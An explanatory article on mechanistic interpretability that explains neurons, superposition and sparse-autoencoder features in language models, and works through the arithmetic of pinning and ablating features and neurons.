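# Sparse-autoencoder features and single neurons: what pinning and ablation reveal about a language model

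## What is a neuron in a language model, and why can it stand for several things?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal parts compute. Choosing which parts to study is the first difficulty, because a large language model produces many thousands of internal numbers for every word it reads, and no engineer gave those numbers a meaning. The oldest candidate for a meaningful part is the neuron, which is one of these numbers. Since 2023, many researchers have instead studied features, which a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts from the first network's activity. To test a neuron or feature, researchers remove it while the model runs (ablation) or hold it at a chosen value (pinning), then look at how the output changes.

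### From tokens to a prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes that architecture in a way suited to analyzing its parts. The model first converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. This running sum, called the residual stream, equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another, while MLP layers work on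 each position separately.

The neurons sit inside the MLP layer, which does its work in three steps. It multiplies the residual stream vector x by a matrix of weights, which gives a longer list of numbers. It applies a nonlinear function to each number on that list, one at a time; a common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It then multiplies the result by another matrix and adds the product to the residual stream. In symbols, leaving out some constants:

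a = ReLU(W_in x), output = W_out a

A neuron is one coordinate of a, the list of numbers after the nonlinearity, and the number at that coordinate is the neuron's activation. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, focuses on a tiny model with the same ratio. The model has one attention layer and one MLP layer, with 128 coordinates in the residual stream and 512 neurons.

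After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total, so adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies the odds of that token by about 2.7. In a one-layer model, a neuron acts on the logits almost linearly, so doubling its activation roughly doubles its contribution to every logit. In a deeper model, later layers transform that contribution before it reaches the logits, which makes its effect much harder to work out from the weights.

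Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Language models use the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p averaged over a large amount of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, and ln 2, about 0.69, if the model split the probability evenly between it and one other token.

### Why a single coordinate might mean something

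There is no obvious reason to study a single coordinate of a vector, and in the residual stream there is, in theory, no reason at all. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it by matrix multiplication, so an engineer could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically but has entirely different coordinates. The stream represents things along directions, which need not line up with any coordinate.

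An MLP layer breaks this symmetry because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The choice of axes therefore changes the result. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and they generally reserve "neuron" for coordinates in such a basis. A privileged basis encourages meanings to line up with neurons during training but does not guarantee that they will.

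The residual stream is less symmetrical in practice than in theory. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that, in a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates took extreme values. Arbitrary axes should not produce such outliers. When the researchers trained models whose stream ran through a random rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream and the models performed just as well. They tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the updates to each weight separately. If they are right, the outliers are a by-product of training and give little reason to expect each coordinate of the stream to have a readable meaning.

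### Polysemantic neurons

Some neurons have a single readable meaning and are called monosemantic. Vision networks, for example, contain neurons that detect curves of a particular orientation. Monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their one-layer model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

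This makes it hard to explain the model neuron by neuron. A researcher cannot tell from that neuron's activation which of the four kinds of text is present. Zeroing the neuron removes whatever it contributes to handling all four, so any resulting damage has no single interpretation.

Some of what researchers count as polysemanticity comes from neurons that track a word's spelling. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neuron activity across pairs of sentences in nine transformers, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Activity overlapped more when two sentences shared a word in different senses ("bank" as lender and as riverside) than when they shared a meaning in different words. A neuron that tracks the written form of "bank" scores as polysemantic on a standard metric, though it doesn't combine two unrelated concepts. The correction seems modest, since on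 the small model GPT-2 their adjusted score reclassified between 6.5 and 10.4 per cent of the neurons that the metric had flagged, which they regard as a conservative lower bound. Shared spelling also can't explain why a neuron would respond to both HTTP requests and Korean.

### Superposition

The best-known explanation for the rest is superposition: the network stores more properties of its input than it has neurons, giving each property its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues call such a property a "feature", a word that later work also uses for the unit an SAE learns, and whether the two coincide is a matter of dispute. If property i is present with strength f_i and has direction w_i, the activation vector is

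h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + …

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A layer with a few thousand neurons therefore has room for a vast number of them. The drawback is interference, which means that a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every other property that is present and whose direction overlaps with it.

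In the smallest case, two properties share a single number, h, which one pushes up and the other pushes down. ReLU(h) then recovers the first property and ReLU(−h) the second, and both results are correct as long as the properties never occur together. In their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that as the properties become rarer, this readout comes to explain nearly all the variance of each, whereas no purely linear readout explains more than half.

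Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements on its own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, they trained a small network to compress five properties of unequal importance into two numbers and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the properties were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

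The pentagon shows why it matters that properties are rare. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31; the others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If one property is present at strength 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying ReLU leaves only the right property, reduced to 0.69. If two properties that are not neighbours occur together at strength 1, each reads 0.19, while the absent property between them reads 0.62. The same subtraction and ReLU then remove both real properties and leave only the absent one.

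How often this can happen depends on sparsity, meaning how rare the properties are. If each of the five properties is independently present on one input in ten, two or more coincide on about 8 per cent of inputs. If each is present on one input in a thousand, they coincide about once in 100,000 inputs. Much of what a language model must represent is at least that rare. Elhage and colleagues cite moderately well-known people, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. Properties that exclude each other are even easier to combine. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and note that languages, which hardly ever share a token, are natural candidates for superposition.

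A layer that represents far more properties than it has neurons must have polysemantic neurons, because the average neuron has to help represent several properties. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy models, which gave it neurons in the proper sense, common properties each got their own neuron and rarer ones shared. In a related toy model that computed absolute values, many of the shared neurons had a large weight for one property and small weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations seem to reflect a single property, and the others show up only at weaker activations. This is a reason to distrust any account of a neuron based only on its top examples.

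Toy models cannot establish what happens in real ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports direct evidence from a trained language model. It describes three neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases, so none of them alone identifies the phrase "social security", but their summed activation separates it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens examined. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) provides broader evidence. In its toy model, heavy superposition makes the loss fall in inverse proportion to the model's width, and four families of open language models match that prediction. However, its argument concerns how a model fits more than fifty thousand tokens into vectors of at most a few thousand coordinates, so it supports superposition in language models generally but provides only indirect evidence about MLP neurons.

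### Polysemanticity without superposition

A neuron can respond to several properties even when the directions that represent them don't overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation is enough to cause this. If two neurons represent two properties along directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both properties.

Bricken and colleagues found a more troublesome case. They imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and text containing four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D. The four never occur together, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron is on for A alone, the model predicts perfectly whenever A occurs. For the other three-quarters of inputs it can only spread its guess evenly over three tokens, at a cost of ln 3 each time:

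loss = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model never knows the answer but always has it down to two candidates:

loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron carries more information, because an on-off signal is most informative when it splits the cases evenly, and a neuron devoted to one input in four does not. The polysemantic neuron is on for both A and B, so its output cannot distinguish them. This differs from superposition, where A and B would have separate directions that a better readout could tell apart.

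Mixing has an advantage under cross-entropy, the loss language models train on, but not under squared error, which gives both arrangements a loss of exactly ½ for the same predictions. The advantage also depends on having fewer neurons than inputs. With four neurons, each input could have its own and the loss would be zero. Scarcity is a safe assumption for language models because language always has more useful distinctions than a model has neurons.

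This was a problem for attempts to train models with clean neurons. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues expected such models to be possible, though they would perform worse. In their toy models, a penalty on activity in the hidden layer was enough to remove superposition. Bricken and colleagues went further and trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic because, as the four-input example shows, limiting how many neurons are active does not limit how many meanings each one has. The team judged the approach "fundamentally non-viable" and turned to decomposing the activations of ordinary models with SAEs, which are trained on squared error.

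That verdict now looks too broad, if not exactly wrong. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) mainly constrained the connections instead of the activations. At OpenAI, they trained transformers on Python code with the usual cross-entropy loss but forced most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places. For a set of simple tasks, the part of the network that performed the task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of equal loss. It often contained neurons with plain meanings, such as one that detects an opening quotation mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the finding to single weights. An automated procedure found readable descriptions for up to 20–30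 per cent of the nonzero weights that matter most to the loss, compared with 0–3 per cent in ordinary models.

Even so, Gao and colleagues found that only some of the units they checked were monosemantic across the whole training distribution, as the four-input argument would lead us to expect. Their models are very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. Anyone who wants to understand a model already in use has to work with its existing neurons or look for better units inside it.

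### From watching a unit to changing it

Everything said so far about what a neuron "stands for" is based on observing when it is active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that such observations establish only an association. A neuron may be active on Korean text even though the rest of the model doesn't use that activity. The same doubt applies to features. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE learns from activations alone, so it could in theory pick up patterns in the text that play no part in the model's predictions.

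Only an intervention can show an effect, and Bricken and colleagues tried two on a feature that is active on Arabic script. They set it to zero on passages where it was active, and they held it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers. Joshi and colleagues would add that a change in the output shows what that particular edit does on the texts tested, but does not by itself establish the mechanism behind the behaviour. For both neurons and features, we can ask what the model gets wrong when the unit is removed and what it writes when the unit is forced on where it would normally be inactive.

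## How does a sparse autoencoder find features?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input to its output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this through a hidden layer in which only a few units are active at once, and each hidden unit is a feature. To train one, researchers run a language model over a large body of text, save the activation vectors from one layer, and adjust the SAE's weights until it can rebuild each vector from a small number of features. The SAE receives only these vectors, without text or labels, so researchers don't specify in advance which features it should find.

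### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let a be the vector of neuron activations at one token. In the design that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns a into a list of feature activations, f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation of a, written â:

f = ReLU(W_e (a − b_d) + b_e)

â = W_d f + b_d

The encoder matrix W_e has one row per feature. Each row is a direction that the encoder compares with the input, and the matching entry of b_e raises or lowers the level at which that feature switches on. The SAE subtracts the constant vector b_d at the start and adds it back at the end, so the features only have to describe how a differs from a typical activation vector. The columns of the decoder matrix W_d are the feature directions, d_1, d_2 and so on. Written out, the reconstruction is

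â = b_d + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + …

Apart from the constant, this is the same kind of sum that defines superposition, with learned directions in place of unknown ones. Training minimizes the following quantity, averaged over all the saved vectors:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + …)

The first term is the squared length of a − â, the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations, none of which can be negative after a ReLU. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's weight. The SAE leaves nearly every feature off if λ is too large and activates many features on every token if it is too small. Bricken and colleagues also held each column of W_d at length 1. Without that constraint, training could halve every activation and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

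### Why sparsity makes the problem solvable

If a layer represents more properties than it has neurons, a dictionary with one feature per neuron is too short to list them all. A longer dictionary has room for more features, but it makes their activations ambiguous. With 512 neurons and 4,096 features, the encoder has to work out 4,096 activations from 512 numbers, and infinitely many sets of activations would produce the same vector. Sparsity narrows the choice by favoring sets in which few features are active.

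The toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which stores five properties as directions in a plane, arranged in a pentagon, shows how the sparsity penalty helps find features. If one property is present at strength 1, the activation vector is that property's direction. The two neighbouring directions, at strength 1.62 each, add up to the same vector. The penalty is λ times the total strength, which is λ for the first description and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the first, correct one. Training favours the wrong description when two properties that are not neighbours occur together, which is also when the ReLU readout fails. Sparse decomposition therefore also relies on such pairs being rare.

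Finding the sparsest description exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves the problem efficiently in general. An SAE approximates the solution with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger methods but chose the SAE, both because it needs little enough compute to train on billions of vectors and because a stronger algorithm might extract properties from the activations that the language model's own layers, which are built much like an SAE, could not.

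The encoder and decoder generally use different directions for the same feature. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda repeated the Anthropic experiment on another one-layer model, with 2,048 neurons. The median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. Nanda attributes the difference to the directions' different purposes. The decoder direction is what the feature adds to the activations when it is present. The encoder direction is used to detect the feature, so it has to tilt away from overlapping features to avoid picking them up too.

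### From toy data to a one-layer transformer

Sparse dictionary learning dates from the 1990s, and in 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo superposition in Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built artificial activation vectors from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions and only a few active at a time. After training, the decoder's columns closely matched the original directions. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought the SAE might find other directions that reconstructed the data equally well. Recovery was almost complete for dictionaries one to eight times the true size, as long as the sparsity coefficient λ stayed within a range spanning nearly a factor of ten. Low reconstruction error was not enough to show that the SAE had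 found the right directions, because an SAE with too small a λ reconstructed the data well from the wrong ones. The team also tried the method on a small language model, where the true directions are unknown, and the results looked different enough from those on the artificial data that the team called for further experiments.

Two groups then reported success on language models within weeks of each other. The first report, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), appeared in September 2023, with Sharkey as a co-author. It found that SAE features were easier to interpret than the units other methods produced. Bricken and colleagues followed in October. They credit Sharkey's group with concentrating on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several approaches.

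To get training data, Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. They saved the activations of the transformer's 512 neurons at 250 tokens in each passage and shuffled them, so that each training batch drew on many different texts. Each SAE then trained on 8 billion of these vectors without repeating any. They found that more data made the features subjectively "sharper". The SAEs ranged in size from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072. The smallest is called A/0, and most of the analysis concerns the next smallest, A/1, with 4,096 features.

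Some features stop responding to anything during training. Because ReLU passes no training signal to a unit that is off, these dead features cannot recover on their own. At four points in the first tenth of training, Bricken and colleagues restarted the features that had been inactive for the previous 12,500 steps. They gave each one a new decoder direction copied from an activation vector, which they chose at random but with a strong preference for vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly. In the finished A/1 dictionary, 168 features were still inactive on 100 million examples, and another 292 were active less than once in a million. The team left both groups out of its analysis and regards the second as a by-product of SAE training. In Nanda's replication, about 60 per cent of 16,384 features were similarly rarely active, and nearly all of these shared almost the same encoder direction,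 which Nanda could not interpret.

Nanda found that about 92 per cent of the remaining features had decoder directions spread over many neurons. A single neuron accounted for much of the decoder direction in about 4 per cent of them, and a group of up to ten neurons did in another 4 per cent.

### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer transformer is a very weak language model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model rather than on the neurons of an MLP layer. The residual stream has fewer coordinates, so training takes less compute, and the team expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. They also suspected that a large model may spread one feature over several layers. Because the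 residual stream is the sum of all earlier outputs, the pieces from earlier layers should add up there, though any pieces from later layers would still be missing.

The equations are nearly the same, with the residual stream vector in place of a. The main difference is that the penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its decoder column, so those lengths no longer need to be fixed. The team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations.

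Dead features were a much greater problem than in the small model. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2 per cent of the features in the smallest SAE were never active, compared with 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest SAE was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 12 times as many live features, or about 12 million.

Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary with N live features had a roughly even chance of containing a concept that appeared a little less than once in N tokens. By that rule, a dictionary would need around a billion live features to have an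 even chance of containing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A concept without its own feature may still be captured in the reconstruction by a combination of other features. For example, a feature for large non-capital cities and one for New York State would together identify New York City. Templeton and colleagues thought it likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that doing so with existing methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

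### Replacing the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose that a single feature is present at strength s and the SAE already has its exact direction. The loss is then

(s − f)² + λf

which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. Even a perfect dictionary would therefore report every active feature as weaker than it is, because the penalty falls on how strong a feature is as well as on whether it is active. What researchers want to limit is the number of active features, known as L0. Ordinary training cannot minimize that number directly, because it changes in jumps and gives no indication of which way to adjust the weights.

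One solution is to fix the number of active features per token in advance. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) replaced the ReLU with TopK, which keeps the k largest feature activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the squared reconstruction error. At equal sparsity, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU ones, and the gap widened as dictionaries grew. The team trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7 per cent of its features were dead, compared with up to 90 per cent in tests without countermeasures. The countermeasures were to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and to add a loss term that trains dead features to predict the reconstruction error.

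With TopK, whether a feature is active depends on how strong the others are, so computing one feature requires computing all of them. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a TopK SAE for GPT-4o with k = 64. After training, the researchers replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold so that they could compute features separately.

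That threshold rule, JumpReLU, can also be used to train an SAE from the start. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note that an encoder's raw reading for a feature is often slightly above zero even when the feature is absent. Say the reading is 5 when the feature is present and 0.5 when it is not. A ReLU can remove the false reading only if the bias lowers both, for example by 1, which leaves 4 and 0. JumpReLU sets every reading below a threshold to zero and passes the rest unchanged, so a threshold of 1 gives 5 and 0. Training sets a separate threshold for each feature, and the loss penalizes the number of active features directly. Although the loss on a single vector can jump as a threshold moves, the average loss over many vectors changes smoothly. The researchers estimate the slope of that average from the readings very close to the threshold.

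On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and randomly chosen features from both were about equally interpretable in human ratings and automated tests. Both kinds had somewhat more features that were active on over a tenth of all tokens. These features were harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06 per cent of a JumpReLU dictionary with 131,000 features. JumpReLU has since become a common choice, and *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which directly compares features with neurons, uses it.

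A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct vectors better at a given sparsity without finding truer features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a direction for every possible input, and so rebuild every vector perfectly with one active feature each, but it would explain nothing. The choice of k also affects how many true features are found. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of them at k = 20 but only 23.4 per cent at k = 50. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers can't compare against them to find out that k is wrong.

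### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary affects which features it contains. Bricken and colleagues' clearest example is base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary A/0, with 512 features, has one base64 feature, which seems to be active throughout such strings. A/1, with 4,096 features, has three. One responds mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that decodes to ordinary text. The next dictionary, with 16,384 features, has many more. This division of one feature into several as the dictionary grows is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues also found it in Claude 3 Sonnet, with one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

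The splits can reflect real differences in what the model predicts. The model's tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit can't follow a single-digit token. The base64 feature for digits therefore supports digits as the next token much less than the base64 feature for letters does. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a model has tight clusters of similar features, which a small dictionary summarizes and a large one separates. If so, getting the dictionary size exactly right matters less. Features from a small dictionary sometimes merge as well as divide in a larger one, so splitting does not produce a strict hierarchy.

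Some narrow features may instead exist because the sparsity penalty rewards them. One of the larger dictionaries contains over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematics or physics. Suppose the model has one direction for "the" and another for physics, at right angles, and both are present at strength 1. Using two separate features would incur a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for "the" in physics, pointing diagonally between them, would rebuild the same vector with a penalty of 1.41λ. Bricken and colleagues accept that their penalty may favor narrow features too strongly, but they think the model itself keeps some of these combinations separate because doing so allows sharper predictions than adding a general "the" effect to a general physics effect.

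The same saving can produce feature absorption, in which a specialized feature takes over from a broader one on some inputs. If a dictionary has one feature for cities and another for Paris, the SAE can build the city direction into the Paris feature and leave the city feature off whenever Paris comes up, since every mention of Paris is a mention of a city. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active feature. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have the same incentive because they limit the number of active features. The city feature then appears to mean "city" but has an exception that is hard to guess from its name. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against taking an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent. The Arabic-script feature in A/1 has a gap of this general kind. It does not activate on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, in exactly the places where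 a different Arabic feature is active.

A feature is a unit of a particular dictionary. A researcher who changes the dictionary's size, sparsity setting, training data or random seed may get different units from the same model. Bricken and colleagues came to doubt that there is always a correct number of features to find.

### How much of the layer do the features capture?

Reconstruction error measures how far â is from a, but a small error can still do damage if it falls on something the model needs. A more direct test is to put â in place of a, let the model run on, and see how much worse its predictions become. Bricken and colleagues compare the result with that of setting the whole MLP layer to zero:

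loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero is the loss with the MLP zeroed. A/1 recovered 79 per cent of the loss added by zeroing the MLP. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features and a low λ, recovered 94.5 per cent.

Bricken and colleagues advise readers to take these numbers with "a significant grain of salt". They expect a long tail of rare features, so each further gain in recovered loss takes more features than the last. Not all the features that contribute to the figure are cleanly interpretable, and some may be polysemantic at low activations. They also consider the figure an overestimate, because zeroing the MLP gives an especially poor baseline. In informal tests, they reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP.

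The share of the loss that an SAE recovers depends on the baseline. In Nanda's replication, the SAE recovered 92 per cent when compared with setting every neuron to zero. But replacing every neuron with its average activation, which removes all information about the text, already recovered 25 per cent. Measured from that baseline, the SAE recovered 89 per cent. Zeroing inflates the score far more in the residual stream, because it wipes out everything the model has computed so far. Gao and colleagues report that their GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2 per cent against a zeroed baseline, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

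High scores also don't guarantee that an SAE has found anything the language model learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs got fairly similar scores for reconstruction and automated interpretability whether the transformer's weights were random or trained. Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled their transformer's weights and found features that mostly responded to single tokens or to seemingly arbitrary sets of contexts. They believe the 79 per cent measures something real mainly because removing or pinning individual features in the trained model changed its predictions in ways that fitted what those features responded to.

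## What is changed when a feature is pinned, a feature is ablated or a neuron is ablated?

In all three interventions, a researcher runs the model on a text up to one layer, changes the activation vector there, and runs the remaining layers on the result. The interventions differ only in how they change the vector. Call the vector at one token x before the change and x′ after it. The vector may hold the activations of an MLP layer's neurons or the coordinates of the residual stream, depending on where the researcher trained the SAE.

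### One formula

An SAE describes x as a constant, plus a sum of feature directions, plus the reconstruction error e:

x = b_d + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + … + e

To pin feature i at a value c, Templeton and colleagues replace f_i with c in this sum and leave every other term alone, including e. Subtracting the old sum from the new one cancels everything except the i-th term, so

x′ = x + (c − f_i(x)) d_i

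*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes pinning as three steps: compute e, overwrite one entry in the list of feature activations, then decode the edited list and add e back. Substituting each step into the next gives the same formula. Pinning is therefore a move along a single direction, and the SAE supplies only that direction and the feature's current activation.

Feature ablation is the case c = 0:

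x′ = x − f_i(x) d_i

Bricken and colleagues used this version on the neuron activations of their one-layer model. Neuron ablation has the same form. If x_k is the activation of neuron k, r is a reference value such as zero or the neuron's average, and u_k is the vector with 1 at position k and 0 everywhere else, then

x′ = x + (r − x_k) u_k

This changes only one coordinate. Setting r to a high value would pin the neuron. The MLP layer multiplies its neuron activations by W_out, so the edit adds (r − x_k) times column k of W_out to the residual stream. Ablating a neuron, like ablating a feature, therefore moves the stream along one fixed direction.

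A feature direction usually involves many neurons. In the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, 27 neurons have coefficients with a magnitude of at least 0.1, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. Ablating that feature therefore raises some neurons' activations and lowers others. Pinning it at a high value can push a neuron's activation below zero, a value ReLU never outputs.

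A researcher can read a neuron's activation directly as a coordinate of x, but needs the encoder to compute a feature's activation.

### The reconstruction error

Because the formula starts from x itself, whatever the SAE failed to rebuild stays in place. Some experiments instead pass the edited reconstruction to the rest of the model. Writing x̂ for the reconstruction, which is x − e, this gives

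x′ = x̂ + (c − f_i(x)) d_i

This version also deletes the reconstruction error e, which can do more damage than editing the feature. For example, replacing GPT-4's activations with unedited reconstructions made its predictions much worse. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids the problem by adding decoder vectors directly to the residual stream.

An experiment that uses the reconstruction can still isolate the edit by comparing the result with the unedited reconstruction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an image classifier, reports its ablation effects this way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers nine language models, also removes features after the reconstruction has replaced the original vectors. Relative to the unedited reconstruction, the edit is again (c − f_i) d_i, but it starts from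 a different point. If the later layers were linear, the same step would change the logits by the same amount from any starting point. That is nearly true of a one-layer model. In a deeper model, the step may have a different effect once e is gone.

Keeping e also has a drawback, because an SAE may capture only part of what the model represents about a concept. When the researcher ablates the obvious feature, the rest stays in e or in other features. A feature ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the concept.

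### Pinning, adding and multiplying

Researchers also change a feature's strength by adding a fixed multiple of its direction to x, whatever the feature's current activation:

x′ = x + α d_i

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents this as a common form of feature steering. One can also multiply the feature's activation by a number m, which adds (m − 1) f_i d_i. The table gives the coefficient of d_i after each edit for a feature that is inactive on one token and has an activation of 3 on another.

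| Edit | Added to x | Coefficient where f_i was 0 | Coefficient where f_i was 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin at 5 | (5 − f_i) d_i | 5 | 5 |
| Ablate | −f_i d_i | 0 | 0 |
| Add 5 | 5 d_i | 5 | 8 |
| Double | f_i d_i | 0 | 6 |

Multiplying a feature's activation cannot turn on a feature that is off. Adding a constant to the activation raises it on every token and keeps its variation from token to token. Pinning sets the activation to c on every token, which removes that variation and weakens the feature wherever it was already stronger than c. Pinning is equivalent to ablating the feature and then adding c d_i.

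These differences can affect the results. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, compared addition with pinning on two Gemma 2 models. It rated the models' answers from 0 to 2 for how well they included a chosen concept while following the instruction in fluent English. Addition scored 0.165 on average and pinning 0.088. The gap was wide in the 2-billion-parameter model and narrower in the 9-billion-parameter one. A variant that raised a feature to the target value but never lowered it scored 0.090, so the gap does not seem to arise because pinning weakens activations that are already strong. Small pin values also had much the same effect as large ones, which *AxBench* calls odd and does not explain.

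A fixed edit is also easier to analyze than one that depends on the text. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write every intervention as an edit Δ added to the activations. Its effect on an output is approximately Δ times the output's sensitivity to changes in that direction. If the edit is fixed, its average effect over many prompts is therefore about Δ times the average sensitivity. An ablation's edit varies with the feature's activation, and the output may be most sensitive on the prompts where the feature is active, so multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity can misestimate the average effect.

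Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on one prompt in ten and is off on the others. On that one prompt, each unit of the feature adds 1 to the correct answer's logit, and on the others it adds nothing. Ablation then lowers the logit by 4 on one prompt in ten, or 0.4 on average, but multiplying the average activation (0.4) by the average sensitivity (0.1) gives only 0.04. A researcher therefore can't reliably calculate an ablation's effect from the feature's average activation and the average effect of adding its direction. Pinning combines ablation with adding the direction, because its edit has a part that varies with the text, −f_i d_i, and a fixed part, c d_i.

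### Which tokens the edit covers

The formulas describe a single token, so the researcher also has to decide which tokens in a text to edit. Templeton and colleagues pin a feature at every token of every input. Bricken and colleagues ablate a feature throughout a passage and record how each token's probability changes.

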